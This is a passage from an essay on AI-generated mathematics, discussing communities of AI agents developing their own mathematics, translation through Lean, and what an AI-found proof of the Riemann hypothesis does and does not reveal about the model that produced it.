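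Figuring out means finding the concepts that first make a confused subject intelligible. Hadari and Koberda's example is the seventeen-page letter to Weil in which Robert Langlands set out the ideas behind the Langlands program. They think AI has so far shown much more promise at producing knowledge than at the other three, and repeat a complaint about OpenAI's October release: "Where are the conjectures?" But they see no reason for this to last, and note that some mathematicians already find chatbots better at explaining papers than the people who wrote them.

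### Mathematics organised in another way

Hadari and Koberda would like to set up many communities of AI agents with different training data, goals and standards of reasoning, let each develop its own mathematics, and compare the results. To give all the communities the same goal, researchers would need a common language or good translations between their languages. Otherwise the researchers might end up like the scientists in Lem's novel *Solaris*, who spend decades cataloguing what an intelligent ocean does and never understand it.

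Lean could supply part of the common language. If two communities can both express a theorem in it, a kernel can check both their proofs. But translating the theorems may not preserve the way a community organises them. Greek geometers proved that (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*² by cutting a square into four pieces, and this result translates perfectly into modern algebra. To them, however, *a*² was an area and *a* was a length, so *a*² + *a* made no sense. Someone who translated their theorems one at a time could check them all and never learn why the Greeks didn't ask questions that seem obvious to us. This is a partial failure of translation, which Davidson's argument allows, and historians can explain it in a paragraph.

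Other differences might be harder to explain. Hadari and Koberda distinguish the concepts a community could develop within a given time from those it could develop with unlimited time. They add that some ways of organising mathematics may be beyond a community's abilities however long it has, which is close to what McGinn means by cognitive closure. The Riemann proof has so far given no evidence for or against this last possibility. Two weeks without a complete explanation is a very short time in mathematics, and the proof shrank to less than a hundredth of its original length in its first five days. It would be evidence for such a limit if experts with AI tutors failed for decades to understand an idea that AI systems routinely used to prove new theorems.

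### Following the proof and following the prover

The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The comparison captures the shock, but AlphaGo's move came without reasons, and players had to judge it by how the game went. A proof contains everything needed to justify its conclusion, and its author, human or machine, has written it so that others can check it.

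For that reason, even a perfect understanding of the proof would reveal little about how Claude found it. One step in the argument joins constructions into a chain, and Alpöge was amazed when Claude proposed that the chain for a sum of length *X* should have √*X* links. A good exposition will explain why √*X* works, but not what happened in Claude's activations that led to the suggestion. Human mathematicians also rarely record their wrong turns in a finished paper, but readers can use their own experience of doing mathematics to fill in some of what is missing. The researchers who simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis now understand an algorithm that a model discovered, but they know no more about the model than they did before.

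A proof checker also cannot replace understanding when nobody can state exactly what to check. Mathlib had a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before there was a proof, and engineers can write precise statements about some programs, such as that compressing and restoring a file leaves it unchanged. But nobody knows how to state precisely that a chatbot will never help anyone build a weapon.
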